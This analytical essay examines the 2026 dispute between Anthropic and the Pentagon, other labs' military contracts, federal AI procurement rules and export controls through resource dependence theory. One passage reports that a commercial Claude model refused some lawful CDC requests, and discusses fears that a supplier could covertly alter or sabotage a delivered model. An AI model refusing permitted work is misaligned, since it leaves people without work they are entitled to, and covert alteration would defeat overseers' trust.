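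But the current share understates what Anthropic was giving up. Its public-sector run rate had grown fourfold between December 2025 and January 2026, and it had projected that this business would reach multiple billions of dollars within five years. Expected growth of this kind gives a lab a reason to please the government even when current government sales are small.

In April, the appeals judges refused to suspend the designation. They gave more weight to the military's needs during a war than to what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company", according to Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

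### The ten conditions for compliance

Pfeffer and Salancik's conditions show where the government's hold was weak. This is how they stood when Hegseth set the deadline:

| Condition | Was it met? |
|---|---|
| Anthropic knew about the demand. | Yes |
| It received a resource from the Pentagon. | Yes, mainly revenue |
| That resource mattered to its operations. | Only slightly |
| The Pentagon controlled the resource, and there was no alternative source. | Half. It controlled its own contracts, but most of Anthropic's revenue came from others. |
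| Anthropic controlled nothing vital to the Pentagon. | No, at least until the Pentagon could replace Claude |
| The Pentagon could see whether Anthropic had complied. | Yes for the contract, less so for the model's training |
| Compliance would not clash with the demands of others Anthropic depended on. | Probably not |
| Anthropic had no control over how the Pentagon worded the demand. | Partly |
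| It was capable of complying. | Yes |
| It wanted to survive. | Yes, though losing the contract alone would not have threatened its survival |

Anthropic could easily have complied, since it only had to sign. Amodei argued that Claude was too unreliable for autonomous warfare. That was a reason not to use Claude that way, but the Pentagon was asking for permission rather than a promise that the weapons would work.

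The wording was less fixed than Hegseth's ultimatum suggested, and a supplier that still hopes to change a demand has a reason to hold out. From December 4 to March 4, Amodei exchanged emails and draft contract language with Emil Michael, the Pentagon official in charge of research and engineering. On March 4, the day Anthropic received notice of its designation, Michael wrote to Amodei, "I think we are very close here."

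It is also unclear how much safer Anthropic would have been if it had signed. The government's lawyers later told Lin that, whatever the contract said, Anthropic could secretly change how a model behaved before delivering it. Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms would not have protected the company from the government's measures. She may have read too much into an argument that lawyers made months afterward. But a supplier had less to gain by complying if officials could not tell whether it had done so.

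Pfeffer and Salancik did not say how many of the conditions must hold, so counting them does not give a probability of compliance. Which conditions were missing matters more than how many, because the missing ones include those that bear most directly on dependence. Under resource dependence theory, the Pentagon would therefore have had little reason to expect Anthropic to comply in response to a threat to the Pentagon's own contracts.

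### How the ban reached private customers

Defense Secretary Hegseth announced on February 27 that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". This threatened far more than Anthropic's business with the Pentagon. A bank that also served the Pentagon, for example, would have had to stop using Claude for its private clients. In Emerson's terms, the government was trying to make Anthropic more dependent on it by closing off its alternatives.

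The formal designation was much narrower, excluding Anthropic from supplying national security systems, directly or as a subcontractor. Lin found that the law gave Hegseth no power to make contractors cut their other ties with the company. *Anthropic sues the Pentagon after being labeled a threat to national security* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most legal experts had thought the same in March. But customers had to decide what to do before any court ruled. Rao's estimate of lost revenue allowed for how likely each customer was to take the broadest reading of the ban, so the threat could cost Anthropic sales even if it had no legal force.

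The executives' declarations named several early losses:

- A partner switched to a rival model for a Food and Drug Administration project, which ended an expected pipeline of more than $100 million.
- The dispute disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million in total.
- One customer paused a $15 million contract.
- A financial technology company cut a $10 million contract to $5 million and cited the dispute with the Pentagon.

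More than 100 business customers also told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it. Even if none of the listed losses overlap, they total roughly $300 million, about 2 percent of the February run rate. That is far less than multiple billions, but the executives wrote less than two weeks after Hegseth's announcement, and some customers would have taken longer to decide.

Anthropic announced in early April that its revenue run rate had passed $30 billion, more than twice the February figure, so customers had evidently not left in large numbers. This does not show that the full ban would have been harmless, because Lin had suspended it on March 26. Sales might also have grown faster without the dispute.

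Anthropic has described the damage differently to different audiences. By September it was saying that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). In the prospectus for its stock market listing, it said instead that it "may experience material revenue losses", according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026). It also warned that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). A company has a reason to emphasize its losses when it is suing over them and to play them down when it is selling shares, although the law punishes it for hiding them from investors. Without a figure for sales lost to the dispute,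 the claim of billions remains an estimate.

The ban also lets us compare the same company at two levels of dependence. Before February 27, Anthropic was risking about $150 million a year in direct Pentagon business. Afterward, by its own estimate, it was risking at least 13 times as much, over the same demand and under the same leaders. The compliance prediction implies it should have become more willing to sign. Instead it kept negotiating for a few days, then sued. This counts somewhat against the prediction, but the full threat lasted less than a month, and the company had good reason to expect a court to reduce it. We do not know what it would have done if the ban had lasted two years.

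### What the Pentagon stood to lose

Agencies stopped using Claude at very different speeds, which gives a rough idea of how much each relied on it. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access on the day of Trump's order. The Treasury removed Anthropic's models within a week. The Pentagon, which had started the dispute, got six months to phase Claude out, and Trump threatened Anthropic with criminal consequences if it did not help in the meantime.

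The military was reportedly using Claude to process intelligence and targeting data in the war with Iran. In June it was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The Air Force's research laboratory told contractors to remove Anthropic's products by September 1, according to TechNews' *封殺速度加快，美空軍內部下令全面移除 Anthropic 期限比五角大廈還早* (2026). On August 31 the Pentagon announced that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok had joined Google's Gemini on GenAI.mil. Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (2026) described the addition as long anticipated.

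Replacing Claude took the Pentagon longer than six months. In mid-September, officials expected to have all classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The replacement was difficult, but the Pentagon had at least three other suppliers to choose from and managed it in well under a year. Replacing a missile maker's production line would usually take much longer.

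Any leverage Anthropic had was therefore temporary, and the company did little to use it. During the negotiations, Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers if it decided Anthropic was the wrong one. A company that wanted to get the most out of the Pentagon's dependence would have made switching as hard as possible.

The Pentagon's threat to leave also turned out to be serious, even though carrying it out during a war was awkward. One reason may be that Hegseth wanted the same terms in every AI contract. If Anthropic had kept its limits, other labs could have asked for limits too. A large buyer may accept a heavy loss with one supplier to keep its bargaining position with the others.

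A new model then gave parts of the government a reason to return to Anthropic. On April 7, while the Pentagon was replacing Claude, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it was deploying for defensive cybersecurity. It briefed senior officials, gave government partners access, and put substantial resources into helping secure critical software, at no cost to national security customers. Later that month, news outlets reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Pentagon, was beginning to deploy Mythos. *Feds want Mythos—and clear usage guidance from the White House* (Kelley and DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that by June, federal agencies wanted the model but had no clear guidance from the White House on using it. Parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 that month, according to *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

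One of Emerson's four ways out of a weak position is to make the other side want what you have. Sharing Mythos had that effect, whatever Anthropic's reasons for doing it. The leverage prediction holds only partly here. Officials kept seeking a product they could not easily get elsewhere, but the state did not protect the company that made it.

### Whether a supplier's control is a security risk

The government's case began with a four-page memo by Michael, which described a model as a "black box" that Anthropic might disable or alter during a military operation. The memo also cited an episode in which an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor about the use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic gave the appeals court media reports that identified the operation as the January 3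 one to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

Michael later added that at a December meeting, Anthropic's leaders had said the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to one of the limits. Lin rightly saw this as an offer of flexibility, but a commander could reasonably object to having to phone a software company for permission in the middle of an operation.

Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, Thayer (2026) makes the broader argument in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. Thayer argues that a company may criticize the government or decline its business, but that military planners face too much uncertainty if the supplier of an essential system keeps control over lawful uses of it.

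Anthropic replied that it had no such control. Once it delivers a model, the company cannot access, change or shut down the model, or see what officials ask it. The limits existed only in the contract, and the company had no technical way to enforce them. A new version of Claude replaces the old one only after the Pentagon and outside cloud companies have tested it. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that Anthropic did not object to the use in the contractor episode.

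Anthropic clearly had the stronger argument about the danger that it might switch off Claude in the middle of an operation. The government offered no evidence against the company's technical account, and Lin found that the government had backed away from this part of its case.

The argument about future versions is harder to answer. The appeals court's majority pointed out that the Pentagon "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber", so it will want new models, and Anthropic shapes the behavior of each new model through training. Testing may miss a refusal that occurs only in rare circumstances. In 2025, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the ordinary commercial version of Claude refused some of its requests. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but the episode shows that a model can refuse a lawful task without anyone at the company deciding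 that it should.

Every lab's models carry this risk, however. According to Lin, the government conceded that Claude was no more dangerous in this respect than other AI models, and that the only difference was its distrust of Anthropic. An open refusal is poor evidence of a plan to sabotage a product in secret, because a company with such a plan would have done better to sign the contract and say nothing.

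### The penalty for refusing and the penalty for speaking

Anthropic spoke publicly, contrary to the silence prediction. Amodei published an essay in January calling for firm limits on autonomous weapons and AI surveillance, spoke to the *New York Times* about them in February, and announced the refusal publicly. He apologized for the tone of an internal memo, written just after the negotiations collapsed and later leaked, that accused OpenAI's leaders of lying, but Anthropic did not change its position on the two limits.

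The courts disagreed about whether Anthropic's speaking out made the punishment worse. Lin concluded that it did. The Pentagon had accepted the two limits for about two years, and had given Anthropic a top-secret clearance in that time. The first mention of a supply-chain risk in the record came after the dispute reached the press, and the bans came the day after Amodei's statement. Michael complained in his memo that the company had become "increasingly hostile" through the press. The appeals court's majority found instead that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the Pentagon considered essential.

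This disagreement affects what other suppliers can expect if they refuse the government's terms. If Lin is right about the motive, a company that refused quietly would probably lose only the contract. If the appeals court is right, a quiet refusal would have brought the same penalty, and only compliance would have avoided it. In dissent, Judge Karen Henderson warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to choose between agreeing and risking a designation.

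Lin's account fits the timing better, though the timing has another possible explanation. Private and public negotiations can both end at a deadline, and here Anthropic's public statement was also its refusal. Hegseth's threat of a designation, made two days before that statement, was tied to the contract terms. The clearest test would be a case in which a lab refused the same terms without publicity.

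Other companies had reason to worry about speaking up for Anthropic, and much of its support in court came through intermediaries. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. Thirty-eight employees of major AI companies filed another brief. Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed one in the Washington case, in their personal capacities. An association or a group of employees can object without making any one company a target, and this may be how dependent suppliers oppose a customer when they don't stay silent.

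### Other explanations for the refusal

Anthropic could afford to refuse because it depended little on government revenue, but that doesn't explain why it wanted to. OpenAI also had large private sales, yet it signed an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's negotiations collapsing. If low dependence were enough to produce a refusal, we would expect OpenAI to have refused too.

The founders' values are a better explanation for the difference. Amodei had written about these dangers before the deadline, and Anthropic said that dropping the limits would "erode the very purpose" for which its founders had started it. Such statements are easy to make and useful in recruiting, but the company kept to its position after the threatened loss had grown to billions of dollars. Its values did not rule out all military work, since it had accepted offensive cyber operations and dropped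 most of its other restrictions.

Anthropic may also have found it easier to keep two existing limits than to impose new ones. It had refused these uses from the beginning of its work with the Pentagon. Dropping the limits under a public deadline would have shown every later customer that its rules were negotiable, so even a company that cared mainly about its reputation might have refused.

Anthropic's governance made it easier to put such considerations ahead of profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose. A trust whose members have no financial stake can elect a majority of the board. These arrangements would have helped the leadership defend a costly refusal to investors, but they did not require the refusal, since directors could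 also have argued that helping the military served the public. A separate class of shares that gives the founders 50.1 percent of the vote on most shareholder matters cannot explain the decision, because Anthropic planned to issue it only just before the listing. Board minutes from February, if made public, would show whether the trust's directors pressed for the refusal or merely accepted it.

Some evidence suggests that staff opinion mattered. The briefs from AI workers suggest that many people with the skills Anthropic needs sympathized with it, so it might have lost researchers if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms. But people who sign a brief are not a representative sample, and some of them worked for rivals, so their support doesn't show that Anthropic's own staff would have left. The evidence about customers mostly points the other way. The businesses that contacted the company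 were frightened, and some spent less. Other customers may have liked the refusal, but Anthropic filed its executives' declarations to prove harm, so the declarations are unlikely to mention them.

Finally, Anthropic may have refused because it expected the Pentagon to give in. Claude was in use during a war, Michael was still exchanging drafts, and nobody had publicly applied such a designation to an American company in a dispute like this. If Anthropic did expect the Pentagon to yield, it misjudged how much the government was willing to lose. But Amodei was offering to help the Pentagon switch suppliers well before the deadline, which would have been odd if he was counting on its dependence.

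## The labs that accepted the Pentagon's terms

OpenAI, Google and xAI agreed to let the Pentagon use their models for anything lawful, which Anthropic refused to do. xAI accepted before Anthropic's deadline, OpenAI on the day of the deadline, and Google two months later. Like Anthropic, all three earn most of their money from other customers.

### Four similar contracts and three later agreements

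The four labs started from almost the same position. In the summer of 2025 the Pentagon gave each a contract worth up to $200 million to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to combat. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of these contracts and amendments, many heavily redacted, which the outlet obtained through a lawsuit.

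Besides supplying software, the labs agreed to advise the Pentagon on its AI strategy, join simulated exercises and forecast the risks of their own future models. In return, the Pentagon could brief them on its missions and give them datasets for testing models on military tasks. A lab that advises on strategy has some say in what the Pentagon will want to buy next, while military test data may draw the lab's research toward the Pentagon's needs. Each side could therefore capture the other, though a contract this small would not redirect a large lab's research by itself.

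The labs' terms diverged when the Pentagon wanted their models on its classified networks, where Claude had been the only one available.

| | xAI | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified agreement | By February 23, 2026 | February 27, amended March 2 | April 27 |
| Permitted uses | All lawful uses | All lawful purposes | Any lawful government purpose |
| Limits made public | None | No domestic surveillance of Americans; no autonomous weapons where existing rules require human control | States that the models are not meant for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without human oversight |
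| Who controls the safety filters | Not public | OpenAI | Google, but it must adjust them at the government's request |

On May 1 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the War Department, listed eight suppliers in *Classified Networks AI Agreements*: OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which by then owned xAI), Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Oracle and a startup called Reflection. The announcement described the permitted use as "lawful operational use" but did not include the contracts. In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) requested the full text and asked whether all eight suppliers had the same terms. Comparisons between the labs therefore rely on the passages OpenAI chose to publish and on press reports about Google's agreement.

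Revenue does not explain who accepted.

| Lab | Pentagon contract as a share of revenue, at most | Response |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | About 23% | Accepted first |
| Anthropic | 0.7% | Refused |
| OpenAI | 0.5% | Accepted, with some limits |
| Google | 0.025% | Accepted, on looser terms than OpenAI |

*Half of the $200 million ceiling, divided by annual revenue: a run rate of $14 billion for Anthropic, about $20 billion for OpenAI, about $400 billion for Google's parent Alphabet, and four times the $107 million that Bloomberg reported for xAI in the third quarter of 2025.*

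xAI fits the compliance prediction, since it had the most to lose relative to its size and signed first. But Google had the least to lose and gave up more than OpenAI did, while Anthropic and OpenAI depended on the Pentagon to about the same degree and gave opposite answers. The figure for xAI is also hard to interpret, because Elon Musk controls both xAI and SpaceX, which sells rocket launches to NASA and the Pentagon. Musk had more government business at stake than the lab's own sales indicate.

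### What OpenAI kept and what it changed

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three red lines: no use of its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores. The published contract language is narrower. It bars the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy already requires human control. Warren points out that no law prohibits lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", and officials decide what is appropriate.

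OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies as they stand today, so the limits would survive if the government loosened its rules. This is plausible for the directive, because the contract cites its 2023 version. But that citation is for a requirement to test autonomous systems, and the published clause on human control has no date.

The technical limits seem stronger because they do not depend on how officials read a directive. OpenAI runs the models in the cloud with its own safety filters, keeps cleared engineers involved, and does not install models on devices such as drones. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board. A Google DeepMind researcher told Fortune that current language models are too large and slow to run on a drone, so keeping them off devices probably makes little difference to the Pentagon for now. A model in a data center could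 still help choose targets.

The first version of OpenAI's contract restricted monitoring of Americans' "private information". Axios' *OpenAI, Pentagon add more surveillance protections to AI deal* (2026) explains that this would have left out location records, browsing histories and financial data that the government can buy from brokers. After several days of criticism from the public and its own staff, OpenAI announced a new clause on March 2 that prohibits deliberate tracking of Americans, including with purchased data. OpenAI also said that intelligence agencies such as the NSA could not use its services without a separate agreement. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later apologized for a deal that had looked "sloppy and opportunistic".

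The amendment closed a gap, but it covers only "deliberate" tracking. An agency that collects Americans' data while looking for something else might not be in breach, and Warren asked the Pentagon about this case.

The Pentagon gave OpenAI a written limit on surveillance three days after it banned Anthropic in a dispute partly about surveillance. One explanation is that OpenAI's clause begins by tying the limit to existing law, so officials could accept it without conceding that a supplier may add its own restrictions. The other is that OpenAI had leverage, because the Pentagon had just told its only classified supplier to leave and a public quarrel with the replacement would have been embarrassing. By late April the Pentagon had other suppliers, and Google got weaker terms. Leverage doesn't easily explain the case of xAI, which signed when the Pentagon most needed a replacement and announced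 no limits, though leverage may help only labs that want to use it.

OpenAI also appears to have privately refused a proposed contract term. A contract document that the Pentagon released to The Intercept described OpenAI models for national security with "minimal refusal rates", meaning they would rarely refuse requests. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that this was an early draft, and that it had rejected the phrase and the Pentagon had removed it. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase is in no active contract with OpenAI.

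If OpenAI's account is right, a lab could refuse a term quietly and still get the contract. That would support the view that Anthropic's publicity made its punishment worse, though the two refusals are not equivalent, because OpenAI had agreed to the term Hegseth considered essential. The unredacted final contract would show what OpenAI refused.

### Google's return to military work

Google is a better test than the other labs because it once gave up military work under pressure and later returned to it. In 2018 it was helping with Project Maven, in which the Pentagon used AI to analyze drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a petition against the project, and several resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms.

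Google returned to Pentagon work gradually. In December 2022 it won a share of a $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract. In February 2025 it dropped the pledge on weapons and surveillance, and that summer it signed the prototype contract. When the Pentagon launched its AI portal GenAI.mil in December 2025, Google's Gemini was the first chatbot on it. The Next Web reports that Google also supplied AI agents for the Pentagon's unclassified systems in March 2026, a month before the classified agreement.

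Google's dependence on Pentagon revenue did not grow enough to explain this. Google shares the cloud contract with three other companies. A full quarter of the $9 billion, spread over five years, would be $450 million a year, or about 0.1 percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue. Alphabet's revenue also roughly tripled between 2018 and 2025, so the company could more easily do without any given contract.

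Google explained its change of view in *Responsible AI* (2025), citing a global contest for leadership in AI and arguing that democracies should lead and that companies sharing their values should work with governments to support national security. It also said it would keep its work consistent with widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Companies tend to give high-minded reasons for profitable decisions, but competition had clearly affected Google before. When it left Maven, Amazon and Microsoft took over the work, so Google lost the business and the Pentagon still got its analysis.

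Political pressure is a better explanation for Google's last step than for its earlier ones. Google bid for the cloud contract under President Biden and dropped its pledge nearly a year before Hegseth ordered all-lawful-uses terms into every AI contract. By April 2026, however, it had seen what happened to Anthropic. It had also lost two antitrust cases to the Justice Department, which gave it another reason to avoid a fight with the administration, although we have no direct evidence that this affected the decision.

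The biggest change may have been inside Google. *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* (Nolan, 2026) quotes current and former employees who said staff had lost much of their influence. Layoffs and the prospect that AI would replace engineers had made people more cautious. According to a former employee who resigned over Maven, Google also closed many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made it harder to organize. Nearly 600 employees signed a letter against the classified deal when news of it leaked, and the total later reached about 1,000, from a workforce roughly twice as large as in 2018. Some employees had never heard of the letter or the deal.

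This fits Pfeffer and Salancik's point about conflicting demands, though the resource here is labor rather than revenue. In 2018 Google's engineers were hard to replace and could harm the company. If they became easier to replace, the Pentagon could get more from Google without paying it more. But leading AI researchers were still scarce in 2026 and were among those objecting, which weakens this explanation.

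Google has declined some military work. In February 2026 it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon competition to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, after an internal ethics review. Tom's Hardware notes that the news came out on the day Google signed the classified agreement. Google could evidently turn down a weapons project without losing its other military work, perhaps because leaving a competition does not restrict what the Pentagon does with a product it has already bought.

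Google's contract expresses an intention that the Pentagon will not use Gemini for domestic mass surveillance or unsupervised autonomous weapons, but experts told Fortune that it creates no enforceable obligation. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI concluded that Google would have to remove any safety filter that blocked a lawful use. He also cautioned that OpenAI had published only a small part of its own contract, so its terms may be weaker than they look.

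### Why one lab's refusal is weak when others accept

The Pentagon started looking for a substitute for Claude before Anthropic had given its answer. The day before Hegseth met Amodei, Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported that xAI had signed and that officials had sped up talks with Google and OpenAI. Defense officials admitted that replacing Claude would be very difficult. But even an inferior substitute can weaken a supplier's position if it makes losing the original bearable.

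Suppose that having no advanced model on its classified networks would cost the Pentagon $500 million, and that it would pay up to $200 million to avoid a supplier's limits. If every lab insists on the limits, the Pentagon should accept them. If one lab does not, and switching to it costs $50 million, the Pentagon should switch. The other labs then lose their contracts, and the Pentagon has the same permissions it would have had if they had agreed to its terms.

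A united refusal becomes less likely as the number of suppliers grows. If four labs decided independently and each had an 80 percent chance of refusing, all four would refuse 41 percent of the time. With eight labs, the chance would fall to 17 percent. In practice, labs watch each other, so the first acceptance makes the next one easier. Google could point out that OpenAI and xAI had already agreed to similar terms, and that the lab that had not agreed was now in court.

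The Pentagon seems to have understood this. It said it wanted many suppliers to prevent "vendor lock", a sensible aim for any buyer. Warren also quotes a press report that officials hoped the May agreements would push Anthropic to drop its objections. The Pentagon even signed with Reflection, which had not yet publicly released a model. Reflection can't replace Claude soon, but its agreement makes Anthropic look more isolated.

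Emerson's remedy for a weak position would have been for the labs to refuse together. Nearly 900 Google and OpenAI employees asked for something close to this in an open letter urging their companies to reject the same two uses that Anthropic had rejected. But an explicit agreement among competitors not to sell on certain terms could break antitrust law, and each lab would be tempted to leave it. OpenAI instead asked the Pentagon to offer every lab the terms it had given OpenAI. That would have given all of them some protection, but OpenAI had negotiated those terms alone and in a hurry.

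A lab may still benefit from refusing the Pentagon's terms after a rival accepts them. It may keep employees or customers who share its objections, and OpenAI faced a customer boycott after it signed. But if the lab refused in order to limit what the military does, these benefits do not achieve that.

### Neutrality rules and the civilian agencies' contract terms

The White House also attached conditions to AI purchases. On July 23, 2025, President Trump signed an order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which told agencies to buy only language models that follow two "Unbiased AI Principles". Models should put factual accuracy first and acknowledge uncertainty, and developers should not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into the models' answers. The order named diversity, equity and inclusion as one such ideology. If an agency cancels a contract because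 a vendor broke the rules and failed to fix the problem, the vendor may have to pay for removing the model.

A lab can probably satisfy this rule at little cost, because the order allows vendors to show compliance by disclosing things like the standing instructions they give a model, without handing over the model itself. Neutrality is also hard to measure, so officials would struggle to tell whether a lab had changed its model or only its paperwork. If compliance did require changing the model, the rule could reach far beyond government sales, because training a separate model for federal agencies is expensive and a lab might prefer to change the one it sells to everyone. The White House budget office issued guidance in December 2025, and the order remains in force.

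The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates purchases for much of the federal government, then drafted a standard AI clause, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). The first version would have given the government a license to use a contractor's system for any lawful purpose, extending the Pentagon's demand to civilian agencies. It would also have banned AI components from foreign companies.

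The GSA softened its proposed clause after suppliers objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June revision pulled back from the broad license and replaced the ban on foreign AI with a preference for American models. It also capped what a contractor could owe for removing a system and gave contractors a chance to fix a violation before losing the contract. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) reports that Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir still objected in August to parts of the revised clause, including the neutrality principles.

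On October 1 the GSA issued the clause before formal rulemaking. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that agencies could use it immediately, while *GSA memo to set AI-specific acquisition rules* (Robles, 2026) gives October 19 as its effective date. The final text includes some further changes that industry groups had requested.

The suppliers did better here than Anthropic did at the Pentagon, and the procedure probably helped. The GSA asked for comments on a draft, so dozens of firms could object to the same paragraph without refusing to sell. Pfeffer and Salancik would expect an organization to comply less when it can influence how a demand is worded. The GSA also had not staked a cabinet secretary's authority on a deadline.

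### Models for a dollar

In August 2025 OpenAI offered its business version of ChatGPT to federal agencies for $1 each for a year. Anthropic made a similar offer within days and included Congress and the courts. Google then charged 47 cents per agency, and in September xAI charged 42 cents for 18 months. The GSA arranged all four deals.

Monopsony alone cannot produce a price near zero, because even a sole buyer has to cover the supplier's cost of making the last unit. Running a model for thousands of officials costs far more than a dollar. The labs also had other customers, and the GSA wanted agencies to use more AI rather than less.

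The offers make more sense as an investment in later sales. Suppose serving an agency costs a lab $600,000 a year, and the lab loses that amount in the first year. If the agency stays, it pays $1.2 million a year for the next three years, giving the lab $1.8 million in profit over that period. The offer is then profitable on average if the chance of keeping the agency is better than one in three. Officials who have built their work around one model may find it inconvenient to switch, which raises that chance.

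Competition among the labs explains why nobody held out for a higher price. Once OpenAI had offered ChatGPT for a dollar, a rival that charged the normal price risked losing the agencies before they had tried its model. The GSA also had some buying power, because it negotiated for many agencies at once and could give a lab access to all of them. The labs may also have hoped to gain political goodwill at little cost. Any goodwill Anthropic gained did not last. Six months after its offer, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products.

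### What the labs and their staff said

The prediction that organizations go quiet to protect their funding already had a poor record outside AI. If it were right, organizations with government money should be less politically active. Chaves, Stephens and Galaskiewicz tested this in *Does Government Funding Suppress Nonprofits' Political Activity?* (2004), using a national survey of religious congregations and a study that followed charities in Minneapolis and St. Paul over time. They found that government funding either went with more political activity or had no relationship to it. An organization that receives public money has more reason to follow politics and probably knows more officials. But political activity includes lobbying for a larger grant, so a charity could become more active while criticizing its funder less.

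Anthropic's designation as a supply-chain risk is a more direct test, because opposing it meant contradicting the Pentagon. OpenAI opposed it in the same document that defended its own agreement. The document's list of questions included whether Anthropic should be designated, and OpenAI answered "No" and said it had told the government so. Altman also kept pressing for Anthropic to be offered OpenAI's terms. His support was qualified, since he suggested that it was bad for society when companies abandoned democratic norms because they disliked who was in power.

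Microsoft, which does a lot of work for the Pentagon, went further and filed in court in its own name. According to MyJoyOnline, it warned of harm to the whole technology sector and agreed with Anthropic that AI should not carry out domestic mass surveillance or start a war independently. Google objected through trade associations. Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Urge Trump to Drop Anthropic Supply-Chain Risk Label* (2026) reported that groups representing Google and Apple had asked the president to reconsider. xAI did not answer Axios's questions about its own agreement, but it may simply have agreed with the Pentagon.

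These statements count against the prediction, though only mildly. OpenAI and Microsoft had their own reasons to oppose a power that the government could use against them next. OpenAI had also just given the Pentagon what it wanted, which made disagreement safer. Palantir's objections to the GSA clause are interesting because governments provide about half of its revenue, a far larger share than at any large lab. But the GSA had invited comments, and responding to an invitation is less risky for a supplier than criticizing its customer in the press.

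Employees spoke more freely than their companies. Nolan's *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (2026) reports that Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, signed one of the employees' court briefs supporting Anthropic. Caitlin Kalinowski, who led hardware and robotics at OpenAI, resigned over its agreement. Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, publicly called the company's terms "shameful" after trying for two months to prevent them. A Google director left in June over the Pentagon contracts, according to Collins's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (2026), and EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026) reported two more departures in October. Google kept the agreement despite the protests and resignations.

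The labs' leaders also sided with Amodei publicly when he called for a slowdown in AI development in September 2026, while the Pentagon was still removing Claude from its classified systems. Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had backed the call. Their support is some evidence that fear of losing government business wasn't keeping these companies quiet, since they could easily have avoided backing the head of a blacklisted company. They may also have had commercial reasons, as Stigler would have suspected, because rules that slow everyone down can protect the leading firms.

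## Export controls, compute and the state's power beyond revenue

A lab that needs little of the government's money can still need its permission to sell. By mid-June 2026 the Pentagon had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, so it had little business left to withdraw. But an order from the Commerce Department, which licenses exports, still made Anthropic switch off its two newest models worldwide. Anthropic's leaders had refused the Pentagon's terms in February, but they obeyed this order the day it arrived.

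### The order of June 12

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which run on the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block dangerous requests. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive cybersecurity.

Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it would need a license before giving either model to a foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. News Times (2026), repeating a Bloomberg report, adds that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone but kept its other models available. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude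 Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the license requirement the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out the two legal grounds Lutnick relied on. A 2018 law allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets the Commerce Department require a license when an item might reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick named that risk, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the concern.

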